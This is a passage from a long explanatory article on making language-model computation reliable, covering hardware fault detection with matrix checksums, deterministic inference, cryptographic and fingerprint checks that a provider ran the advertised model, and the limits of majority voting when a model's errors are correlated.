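There is another way to get these sums. Multiplying a matrix by **1**, a column of ones, adds up each of its rows, and (AB)**1** = A(B**1**) because matrix multiplication is associative. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by this column gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, as before.

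Suppose a fault changes the 50 to 54. The second row of the product now adds up to 97 instead of 93, so the check fails. The column sums should be 62 and 72, but the second is now 76. The wrong entry is therefore in the second row and second column, and subtracting 4 corrects it. Hamming's overlapping parity checks locate a flipped bit in much the same way.

The check takes little extra work on large matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes 4,096³ multiplications, while A(B**1**) takes 4,096². In practice, the sums and the copying of data also take time, and AEGIS with full coverage slowed training by up to 2.6 per cent. The check misses errors that cancel out, such as +4 and −4 in the same row, but using random weights instead of ones makes this unlikely.

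This works because A and B determine their product, so the machine can calculate a reference value without knowing the product in advance. It can use that value to check the multiplication, but not to check whether the model's answer is right.

### Rounding and false alarms

The example used whole numbers, but models typically use low-precision formats such as bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. If the exact entries in a row of the product are 301 and 305, the machine stores 300 and 304, which sum to 604. The other calculation, done more precisely, gives 606. The check fails even though the hardware is working correctly, and a real fault that changed an entry by 2 would look the same.

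A designer can allow for this by ignoring differences below some threshold, but a high threshold misses real faults and a low one causes false alarms. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran into both problems when they studied 15 machines with real faults in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. With bfloat16, the check raised false alarms on healthy machines. With the more precise float32 format, it found nothing on most of the faulty ones. The researchers suggest that many errors were too small to exceed the threshold or happened outside the matrix multiplications. The check may also have reduced the load on the machines enough to make the faults rarer.

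AEGIS avoids much of the rounding problem by using precision that the hardware already has. Modern GPUs often multiply bfloat16 numbers but add the products in float32, and round to bfloat16 only at the end. AEGIS calculates its checksum before that rounding, when the entries are still 301 and 305 and add up to 606. When Lei and colleagues injected errors of various sizes, the errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for a checksum of the rounded results to detect them as reliably as AEGIS did.

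Some rounding error remains, so AEGIS treats a large difference only as a possible fault. It saves the relevant row of A and the matching row of the result, then repeats that part of the multiplication later, preferably while the GPU is waiting for data from other GPUs. It confirms a fault only if the two results differ in at least one bit. A false alarm therefore requires only a small extra calculation and doesn't halt the training run, so the threshold for rechecking can be low.

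*V-ABFT* (2026) instead tries to set the threshold just above the largest expected rounding error. It raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each tested configuration, and it detected every flip in the bits that most affect a number's value. It was less reliable for bits with a smaller effect, because flipping them can cause errors as small as rounding errors.

Matrix checksums don't cover a model's other operations. AEGIS checks some of these by comparing results that training already calculates twice. Training first runs the model forward to get its predictions, then works backward to calculate how each weight should change. To save memory, the software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them in the backward pass. AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the two versions. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents, and matrix checksums and related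 warnings found the other six.

### Replay needs repeatable arithmetic

Comparing two results bit by bit only makes sense if healthy hardware produces the same bits each time. Computers don't guarantee this, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary with timing. This is also one reason a model's answers can vary between runs.

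Zheng and colleagues therefore made ByteDance's training deterministic. They fixed the random seeds, the choice of GPU routines, the order of additions and the order in which machines combine their results. The time per training step changed by less than 0.01 per cent, and debugging took 70 per cent less time. Even changing the cluster size can hide a fault. In one experiment, moving a job from 64 healthy GPUs to 128 changed the loss more than a defective GPU did.

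Their diagnostic system, SDCHunter, relies on this repeatability. After a suspicious event, it splits the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data, and compares fingerprints of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. If the fingerprints differ and it isn't clear which half is wrong, it runs a third copy on spare machines and takes a majority vote. Training can resume within an hour without the suspect group, while engineers look for the defective GPU separately. SDCHunter had handled 40 incidents when the paper was submitted. In a separate test, it detected 91 per cent of artificial faults.

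The vote, like von Neumann's designs, depends on failures being independent. That assumption is reasonable here because two worn GPUs are unlikely to produce the same wrong number at the same point.

### What corruption does to training

Many corrupted numbers do no noticeable harm. A bfloat16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and seven fraction bits. Flipping the last fraction bit of 0.5 changes it by less than 1 per cent, while flipping the top exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10^38. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits during the training of small language models, much more often than real hardware would. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the final loss. The worst flips produced NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result and spreads to later calculations. Errors in the backward pass caused most of the damage because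 they directly corrupt the weight updates.

Real hardware faults can alter a model without any visible sign. On the 15 faulty machines that Ma and colleagues studied, the loss during pretraining stayed nearly identical to that on healthy hardware, but the weights drifted apart from those trained on healthy hardware. When the researchers trained an existing model further on specific tasks, most of the resulting models were about as accurate as those trained on healthy hardware, and their answers differed no more than if the training examples had come in a different order. But on one machine, the loss jumped near the end of training for a reading test, and the model's accuracy on that test was zero, compared with 91 per cent on healthy hardware.

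*TrainSDC*, by Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), complicates the finding that errors in the forward pass are mostly harmless. The researchers corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1 per cent of training steps. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much each token influences the processing of another, barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage of any forward-pass errors. Errors elsewhere in the forward pass often raised the loss more at first, but the effect faded. Altenbernd and colleagues put their errors into the inputs of matrix multiplications, while Xia, Xu and colleagues put theirs into the outputs of the model's components, so both results may be right. Either way, an engineer who watches only the loss will miss some of the harmful errors.

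The effect of a hardware fault also depends on its type. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent GPU defects in 7,664 training runs. Models tolerated infrequent errors, but defects in some circuits, or with some number formats, made training fail even at moderate error rates.

Altenbernd and colleagues found that repeating the latest training step after detecting a harmful error could largely undo the damage. This should work well for intermittent faults, but a defect that affects the same calculation every time would probably corrupt the repeated step too, unless a different GPU ran it.

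### What corruption does to answers

Hardware faults can also change the answers of a model whose training went well. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per trial while three small open models answered questions from 13 test sets. Average accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 5.01 points on mathematics and coding.

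In the multiple-choice tests, the first token of the output determined the answer, so a computation error did the most harm at that point and almost none later. In longer answers, a flipped bit in a stored weight tended to do more harm than a computation error, because the model kept using the corrupted weight. Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results, which adds little computation when the answer is long.

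Hardware faults still account for a small part of wrong answers. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the models in the study, answered 84 per cent of the questions in a yes-or-no test correctly without a fault, and 79 per cent with a computation error at the first token. Even if the hardware corrupted every answer in this way, about three quarters of the wrong answers would still come from the model itself.

Real faults are much rarer than that, but a single defective GPU can produce many of them. Meta warns that one faulty device can affect thousands of users before engineers identify it, and that its errors can bypass privacy rules. Running the same request on a second GPU would expose many of these errors, if two healthy GPUs give identical results.

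## Can we prove which computation produced an answer, and would that make it correct?

Two healthy GPUs don't always give identical results. Even a single GPU can produce different answers to the same question when its server is busier, so a mismatch between two runs doesn't prove that anything went wrong. This makes it harder for an engineer to find a faulty chip, or for a suspicious customer to show that a company is running a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

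An answer is reproducible if the same input always gives the same output. It has computational integrity if the stated model ran on the stated input. It is correct if it is right for the task. Suppose a company runs DeepSeek-V3 at temperature zero on a server that repeats its results exactly, and the model gives Kalai's birthday as 1 January every time. The company also attaches a valid proof that DeepSeek-V3 produced this date from this question. The answer is reproducible and has integrity, but it is incorrect because Kalai was born in autumn.

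### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A model's answers often aren't repeatable even at temperature zero, where they should be, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 + 1 can come to either 256 or 258.

A GPU's cores work in parallel and can finish in any order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that this timing has almost no effect when a model answers questions, although many engineers had blamed it for inconsistent outputs. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits each time. Timing does affect some calculations in training.

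The order of addition changes with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. When the batch is large, there are enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core computes whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds the partial results. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

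The resulting differences are tiny, and they change which token the model picks only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", which are both correct because Queens is part of New York City.

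The lab then replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, with batch-invariant ones, which add up the numbers for a request in the same order regardless of batch size. For example, a kernel might always split a sum of 1,000 terms into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing the number of pieces based on how many cores are idle. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

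### What reproducibility costs

In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Soon afterwards, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent.

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for serving language models, offer a batch-invariant mode in 2026, but users have to switch it on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes vLLM's version as beta. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, answers can be repeatable even above temperature zero if the user fixes the seed, the number that determines the random choices.

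The modes can be much slower than those early tests suggest. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that they took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, with the largest gaps on overloaded servers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch of 11 needed a repeatable answer, the other ten also had to use the slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56 per cent. Most of this slowdown looks avoidable, because many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and answers vary when software switches between them as the batch changes. Detent chooses the kernels in advance and takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings.

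Reproducibility doesn't make the answers more accurate. Xin and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With SGLang's standard settings, changing the load changed the solution text for 790 problems and the final answer for 33. Accuracy was between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent with these settings, and 93.6 per cent in the reproducible, batch-invariant mode.

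Developers have a better reason to use exactly matching arithmetic in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and learns from their scores. One program often generates the answers while another updates the weights, and if the two round differently, the updates use slightly wrong probabilities. In one of Xin and colleagues' training runs, the average score fell from 0.73 to 0.44 with standard software but rose to 0.84 with exactly matching arithmetic.

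Repeatable arithmetic also gives a simple test of integrity. Anyone with the same weights, software and type of GPU can run the request again and compare every bit of the output. But most customers use a hosted model because they can't run it themselves, so they can't do this test.

### Comparing fingerprints

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes the main threat as a provider that charges for a large model but runs a smaller one. The provider could also store the weights at lower precision than advertised, or cut answers short.

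Substituting a different model changes the output scores far more than rounding does. Pal and colleagues ran three-token texts through several small models, recorded the scores for every possible next token, and added up the absolute differences between runs. Changing the batch size, which affects only rounding, produced a total difference of at most 10.9. Storing the weights in 8 bits produced at least 3,499, and one step of further training on a single example produced at least 471. A checker can therefore ignore differences caused by rounding and still detect when a very similar model has been substituted.

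Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TopLoc*, use this gap to make checking cheap:

1. For every 32 tokens of the answer, the provider takes the values from the model's last layer and keeps the 128 largest, with their positions.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through those 128 points and sends the coefficients with the answer. They take up 258 bytes, while the full set of values for an 8-billion-parameter model would take 262 kilobytes.
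3. The checker runs the stated model on the question and the finished answer. Because the text already exists, the model can process many tokens at once, which is up to 100 times faster than generating them one by one.
4. The checker finds its own 128 largest values and compares them with the polynomial at the same positions, allowing for small differences.

In their tests, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms. The customer has to trust whoever runs the check instead of the provider, and the checker needs the weights and a suitable GPU. Checking a random sample of requests takes less computation than checking them all. If a provider cheats on 1 per cent of requests and can't predict which will be checked, 500 random checks have a 99.3 per cent chance of including at least one request where it cheated.

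The fingerprint shows that the stated model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could have a smaller model write the answer, then run the stated model over the finished text to get a valid fingerprint. This would cost much less than generating the answer with the stated model.

### Proving the computation cryptographically

A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a computation was done properly without revealing secrets such as the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves a computation was done properly but doesn't yet hide everything.

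The provider first converts the model to an integer version with a fixed rule for every rounding step, because a proof needs one exact result. The provider then publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that would almost certainly change if any weight did. After running the model, it commits to the intermediate values. Each step of the calculation becomes an equation that those values must satisfy.

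There are too many equations to check one by one, so the proof combines them using random weights. As in the matrix checksum, the weights stop errors such as +4 and −4 from cancelling. With weights of 17 and 5, the total is off by 48. The weights come from a hash (a scrambled summary) of the commitments, so the provider can't know them before fixing its values. Sable does this with polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so comparing them at a random point chosen from about 2^124 possibilities will almost certainly reveal a difference.

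Solberg calculates that a false claim has at most a 2^-103 chance, or about 10^-31, of surviving any one round of the proof. This bound applies to a provider deliberately trying to cheat, whereas a CRC's one in 4.3 billion is for random damage. The proof also covers the random choice of tokens. The seed depends partly on a number from the customer, so the provider can't try different seeds until it gets an answer it likes. The customer needs to trust only the cryptography, the checking software and the published commitment.

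The time needed to produce a proof is falling quickly. When Pal and colleagues tested an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters, proving one token took 370 seconds and proving 100 took about ten hours. Sable proves a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents, although all but 16 of those tokens belong to the question. Proving the request takes 50 times as long as running the integer model and about 90 times as long as running a fast conventional version. Checking the 135-megabyte proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core and doesn't require the model's weights.

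The conversion to integers makes the model slightly worse. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same top token as the original at 86 per cent of positions. Two newer models scored 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points lower on tests of knowledge and mathematics after conversion. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and roughly 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

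Solberg compares it with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. FlashProve works on a model with 400 billion parameters and processes about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. By default, though, each proof checks only one token. It also doesn't check random sampling, and if a provider cuts an answer short, the shortened answer still passes.

### Relying on trusted hardware

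Some processors, including Nvidia's H100 GPU, support attestation, which lets a customer check which software is running on them. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When a program starts in a protected area of memory, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded software and weights and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one for the expected software and weights. Attestation doesn't require a second run, and the extra work is mostly encrypting data on its way in and out, so it should take far less computation than a cryptographic proof.

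In exchange, the customer has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the H100's stated protections don't cover sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious gap if the customer distrusts the provider, because the provider has physical access to the machine. The signature also covers only what the chip loaded, so a GPU that then gets the arithmetic wrong because of a faulty multiplier can pass.

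### What integrity is good for

| Problem | Fingerprints | Cryptographic proof (Sable) | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider runs a smaller model | Detected | Detected | Detected if the hash covers the weights |
| A small model writes the text and the stated model processes it afterwards | Missed | Detected | Detected if the hash covers all the software |
| A hardware fault changes the answer | Sometimes detected | Detected | Missed |
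| The stated model gives a wrong answer | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The first row is probably the most useful. If a model scored 90 per cent on a test, that score does not measure the accuracy of a cheaper model sold under the same name. Proof that the tested model produced an answer lets a customer apply the test result to that answer, provided the customer's questions are similar to those in the test. An auditor investigating a harmful answer can use the same kind of proof to establish which model gave it, and a developer with a reproducible system can generate the answer again and look for the cause.

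None of the methods can detect the problem in the last row, because they all compare the computation with what the stated model should have done. The weights, the question and the seed fully determine the model's correct output, so there is a reference value even if nobody has computed it, but that value can still be the wrong date of birth for Kalai. For some tasks, a proof can show that the answer itself is correct, but only if there is a specification to prove it against.

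## Does asking the same model many times remove its errors?

When a question comes without a specification, as most do, the easiest remedy is to ask it again. A program can put the same question to a model 40 times and return the most common answer. Xuezhi Wang and co-authors introduced this method in 2022 and called it self-consistency. It resembles the majority vote of three circuits, but uses samples from one model instead of copies of the hardware. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and the hope is that correct reasoning repeatedly leads to the same answer while mistakes lead to many different ones. The gains were large for the models of that time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) cites gains of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 11 and 12 points on two other sets.

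Redundant circuits with independent failures can do far better than that. On at least one task, a language model has achieved the same thing.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER got all of them right, although language models that wrote out the whole solution by themselves had mostly failed beyond five or six disks.

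MAKER has three parts:

1. Each call to the model makes one move. The call receives the rules, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position. The next call starts from that position and sees none of the earlier work.
2. For each move, the program keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
3. The program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and samples again.

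Voting is affordable because each call asks for only one move. Two replies count as the same vote only if they match exactly, and the chance that every move in a reply is correct falls exponentially with the number of moves. The expected cost therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The chance that a vote picks the right move has a simple formula. Suppose the model gives the right move with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong move, which is the worst case for a vote. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right move k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong move k ahead, and it is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. This holds for every such sequence, so (p/(1 − p))^k is also the odds that the right move wins, and the step is right with probability

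1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For p = 0.99, a lead of k votes gives odds of 99^k to 1 that a step is correct. With a lead of three votes, the odds are 970,299 to 1, so a run of 1,048,575 steps has 1.08 errors on average and finishes without any only about 34 per cent of the time. With a lead of four, the odds are 96 million to 1, and the whole run succeeds about 99 per cent of the time. The extra vote adds about one call per step. A task a thousand times longer would need a lead only one or two votes larger than that, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

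In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, mostly at a temperature of 0.1. It got 0.22 per cent of steps wrong, which would mean about 2,300 errors over the full puzzle without voting. With a lead of three votes, the formula gives it a 98.9 per cent chance of a perfect run. The even smaller gpt-4.1-nano got 36 per cent of steps wrong and would have needed a lead of 29. Llama-3.2-3B got every step wrong, so voting could not correct its errors.

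### Did the errors repeat?

The formula holds only if the error rate is low at every step, and a low average doesn't guarantee that. Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found no step that it got wrong both times.

This test is fairly weak. At an error rate of 0.22 per cent, each run would contain only about 22 errors. If a step that failed once had a 10 per cent chance of failing again, the test would still find no repeats about one time in ten. It also covered less than 1 per cent of the puzzle, so it would probably have missed a few unusually hard steps, any one of which is enough to make a run fail.

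The full run did contain a hard step, step 10,241, which took 18 votes, far more than any other. The position lists each peg's disks from bottom to top, but in some replies the model misread one list as top to bottom. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The right move eventually won, probably with some luck. Two wrong answers in the sample replies had the same illegal move but different versions of the resulting position, so they counted as separate candidates and the vote for that move was split.

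Discarding suspicious replies helped with such steps. The error rate rose from roughly one in 1,000 to one in ten when replies ran past about 700 tokens. In one example, the model tried to move a disk underneath another, found three legal moves where there should have been only one, and repeated itself until it reached the length limit. If all steps were equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole puzzle. The actual number was much higher when the program accepted long replies and repaired malformed ones, and it fell when the program discarded them.

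### What the puzzle supplied

The puzzle gave MAKER several things that most work doesn't, including a full strategy in the prompt: move disk 1 clockwise on every other turn, and on the turns between make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of the work, describes it as flawless execution of a known plan. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can do the same, but they wanted to test whether a model could follow instructions for a million steps, and the puzzle is a fair test of that.

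The task's entire state was also tiny and exact, with 20 numbers in three lists. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models the loss, called a handoff tax, when one call passes its work to the next as a summary. In the paper's worked example, this loss spoils about 2 per cent of handoffs. MAKER makes about a million handoffs. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of losing something important, only about 35 per cent of runs would succeed, even with perfect voting.

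Finally, a program that compares answers character by character will almost never find a match between two correct summaries of a contract. Something has to judge whether the summaries mean the same thing, and that judgment can also be wrong.

In a smaller trial, Meyerson and colleagues let the model decide how to split up multiplication problems. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini got every problem with two five-digit numbers right, and about 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers.

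Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried MAKER's kind of voting on a different puzzle and had much less success. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again contained the best strategy, each call made one move, and the first move to lead by three votes won. These are the shares of runs that GPT-5.2 completed:

| Pieces of each colour | Moves | With voting | With lookahead |
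|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

Task length can't explain the results in the voting column, since the model nearly always finished 288 moves and never finished 255. Most steps had almost no errors, but at 15 pieces GPT-5.2 was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. Requiring a larger lead makes errors on such steps more likely if the wrong replies agree. When p is 0.4, the formula gives the right move a 23 per cent chance of winning the vote with a required lead of three, and 12 per cent with a lead of five.

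Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is the lookahead in the last column. When the votes on a single move disagree, the system asks the model to play eight moves ahead, once from the current position and once from the position before it, and then votes on the moves these sequences make at the current step. This works because the model is given a different question instead of the same one again. The system would still accept a wrong move if the votes for it were unanimous.

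### Independent samples can share an error

Voting, like retrying, does not help with questions that a model always gets wrong. If one model errs 1 per cent of the time on every question, and another always gives the same wrong answer on 1 per cent of questions and is right on the rest, voting can reduce the first model's errors but not the second's.

| | Errs 1% of the time on every question | Always errs on 1% of questions |
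|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one answer | 99% | 99% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 99.999% | 99% |
| Questions wrong in both of two runs | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Asking every question twice and counting the repeated errors distinguishes these models. Meyerson and colleagues therefore ran the right kind of test, but it was too small.

In both cases the samples are independent given the question, because one draw has no effect on the next. But an engineer who doesn't know which questions are hard learns something from a wrong answer, namely that the question is probably a hard one and the next answer is likely to be wrong as well. If p is the success rate on a question and p̄ is its average over all questions, the correlation between two answers to the same question is

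ρ = variance of p / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

This is 0 for the model that errs at random and 1 for the model with fixed gaps.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured how success rates varied between sessions and between problems. A small Llama model answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. The success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions, and this variation produced a correlation of 0.0007. Success rates differed so much between problems, however, that the overall correlation was 0.40. Repeated samples on the same problem were independent, but that did not remove the errors.

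### Where voting stops improving

As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often. Accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct, and more samples can't raise it above that share.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how quickly voting settles on the model's most frequent answer. If a question has A possible answers and the most frequent one is more probable than the runner-up by a margin γ, then K votes fail to return it with probability at most (A − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2). With ten possible answers and a margin of 0.2, 341 votes are enough to return the most frequent answer at least 99 per cent of the time, and usually far fewer are needed.

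The bound does not depend on which answer is right. Neither does the level of agreement, which some systems use as a measure of confidence. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that, as the model is asked more times, the level of agreement approaches the probability of the model's most probable answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

The right answer wins a vote if it gets more votes than any other single answer, even if it gets less than half. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) analyses this for questions with three options. Suppose the model picks the right option 40 per cent of the time. If it picks each wrong option 30 per cent of the time, the chance that the vote is right approaches 100 per cent as votes are added. That chance instead approaches zero if the other 60 per cent all goes to one wrong option. One sample is then right 40 per cent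 of the time, a majority vote of three samples 35 per cent, and a majority vote of 101 about 2 per cent.

Even with a realistic number of calls, the accuracy of a vote depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) considers a model that is right 30 per cent of the time and abstains 10 per cent of the time. With 16 calls, the vote is right 7.4 per cent of the time if all the errors are the same and 88.7 per cent if they are spread evenly over 32 wrong answers. This is why self-consistency suits arithmetic, where many different slips are possible and each tends to give a different number. But if the model misunderstands the question, it gives the same wrong number repeatedly.

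In Bay and Yearick's experiment, a single answer was right about 27 per cent of the time. Voting raised this to 45 per cent by about 64 samples, and further samples added little. At least one of the 256 answers was right for 88 per cent of the problems, so a good enough checker could have nearly doubled the score by picking out correct answers that voting missed. In older records of GSM8K that they re-analysed, voting raised Llama-3-8B from 77 to 87 per cent and Llama-3-70B from 93 to 97. These gains are far smaller than 10,000 independent votes should produce.

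Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested the same limit on 13 open models with up to 30 samples per question. The theory predicted the vote's accuracy to within half a percentage point on average. On GSM8K, voting did not improve accuracy, which was 34.3 per cent for one sample and 34.1 per cent for a vote of five. The prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, which probably gave the models little chance to make different mistakes.

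When the models saw earlier answers and could revise their own, accuracy rose to 61.9 per cent. But the gain was about 26.5 points whether a model saw one other answer or 29. Fortuna and Bertalanič think much of the gain came from the chance to reason before committing to an answer.

Averaging a model's numerical answers also leaves most of the error in place. On rough estimates of unknown quantities, about 87 per cent of the squared error was common to all of a model's samples, and averaging reduced the error by only about 6 per cent.

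### When a model gives the same answer every time

Voting across repeated runs helps least when a model gives the same answer each time. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of people, and a Llama model did so for 84 to 90 per cent. For the group of voters that the models represented worst, using five runs was no better than using one.

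*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found something similar for questions about legal documents. On 30 test items, taking a vote over three identical requests changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. Voting overrules minority answers whether they are right or wrong, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Varying the requests helped slightly on those items, by up to 1.11 points, but on 93 further items the effect of varying them ranged from −1.02 to +0.36 points.

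The same wrong answer can also win repeatedly when the task is more open. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) had models plan workflows, which are sequences of tool calls where later steps depend on earlier ones. On 24 of the 25 tasks where a wrong workflow won the vote among Qwen3.5-9B's samples, the same workflow won again in a second set of samples. Many of these workflows were well formed but had a subtle mistake in the choice of a tool or in how one step used another's output. Generating the workflows by a different procedure barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, which made the same mistake on 14 of 15 tasks. It helped GPT-4o-mini more, with the same wrong workflow winning on only 5 of 22 tasks. Changing how a model approaches a task can therefore change its most common answer, but not reliably.

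### Failure rates calculated from random seeds

Some papers claim failure rates close to those of hardware by assuming that samples with different random seeds fail independently. One example is *The Six Sigma Agent*, named after a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million. The system splits a task into small actions, samples each one several times across different models, groups answers with similar meanings, and chooses the largest group. It starts with five samples and goes up to 13 if they disagree. Patel and colleagues say this reduces an error rate of 5 per cent per action to 3.4 per million.

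The paper presents the figure of 3.4 failures per million as an experimental result, but according to an appendix, the failure rates follow directly from the binomial formula for the chance that most of 13 independent votes are wrong. With a 5 per cent error rate, that formula gives about 1.0 per million, so the 3.4 looks like the target rather than a count of failures.

The bigger problem is that a new seed can change which answer is sampled but not the model's probabilities. Samples from different seeds are therefore independent given the question, but the binomial formula also requires the error rate to be 5 per cent on every question.

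Patel and colleagues' own measurements show that this condition fails. They report an error correlation of 0.42 for one model, 0.18 after raising the temperature, and about 0.08 with models from different families. They also give a bound on the failure rate when errors are correlated,

(1 − ρ) × (failure rate if independent) + ρ × (error rate of one model).

With ρ = 0.08 and an error rate of 0.05, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 failures per million, which is more than a thousand times the advertised 3.4. The real rate could be lower, since this is an upper bound, but the bound doesn't justify the advertised figure.

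The paper nevertheless concludes that the design tolerates a correlation ρ of about 0.99. This seems to be an algebra error, because the paper's expression is the solution for 1 − ρ. With 13 votes, the largest correlation that keeps the bound below 3.4 per million is about 0.00005.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct errors that all the models share. Even rare shared errors matter at such low failure rates. If the models always misread the same one invoice in a thousand, the system fails at least 1,000 times per million invoices, whatever seeds it uses.

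## Do different models, or the programs they write, fail independently?

Changing the seed doesn't remove a model's gaps, so the next option is to use different models. Companies train their models separately, on data that only partly overlaps, so one model might correctly read an invoice that another misreads. Software engineers once hoped that programs written by different people would fail independently in the same way.

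### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Copies of one program share every bug, so in 1978 Algirdas Avizienis and a colleague proposed N-version programming. Several teams each write their own program separately from the same specification, all the programs run on every input, and the system uses the majority output. If the programs fail independently, the vote should reduce failures as sharply as it does for circuits.

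Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* in 1986. Engineers were already using multi-version programming by then. Two separately written programs controlled the flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed. In Gothenburg, a disagreement between two railway programs turned the signals red. Some supporters also expected to save money, because voting would allow each version to be less reliable, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

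Knight and Leveson suspected that people who work separately still make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program checks a set of radar points against 15 conditions, many of them geometric, to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program then ran on one million more random inputs. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had been through several million tests.

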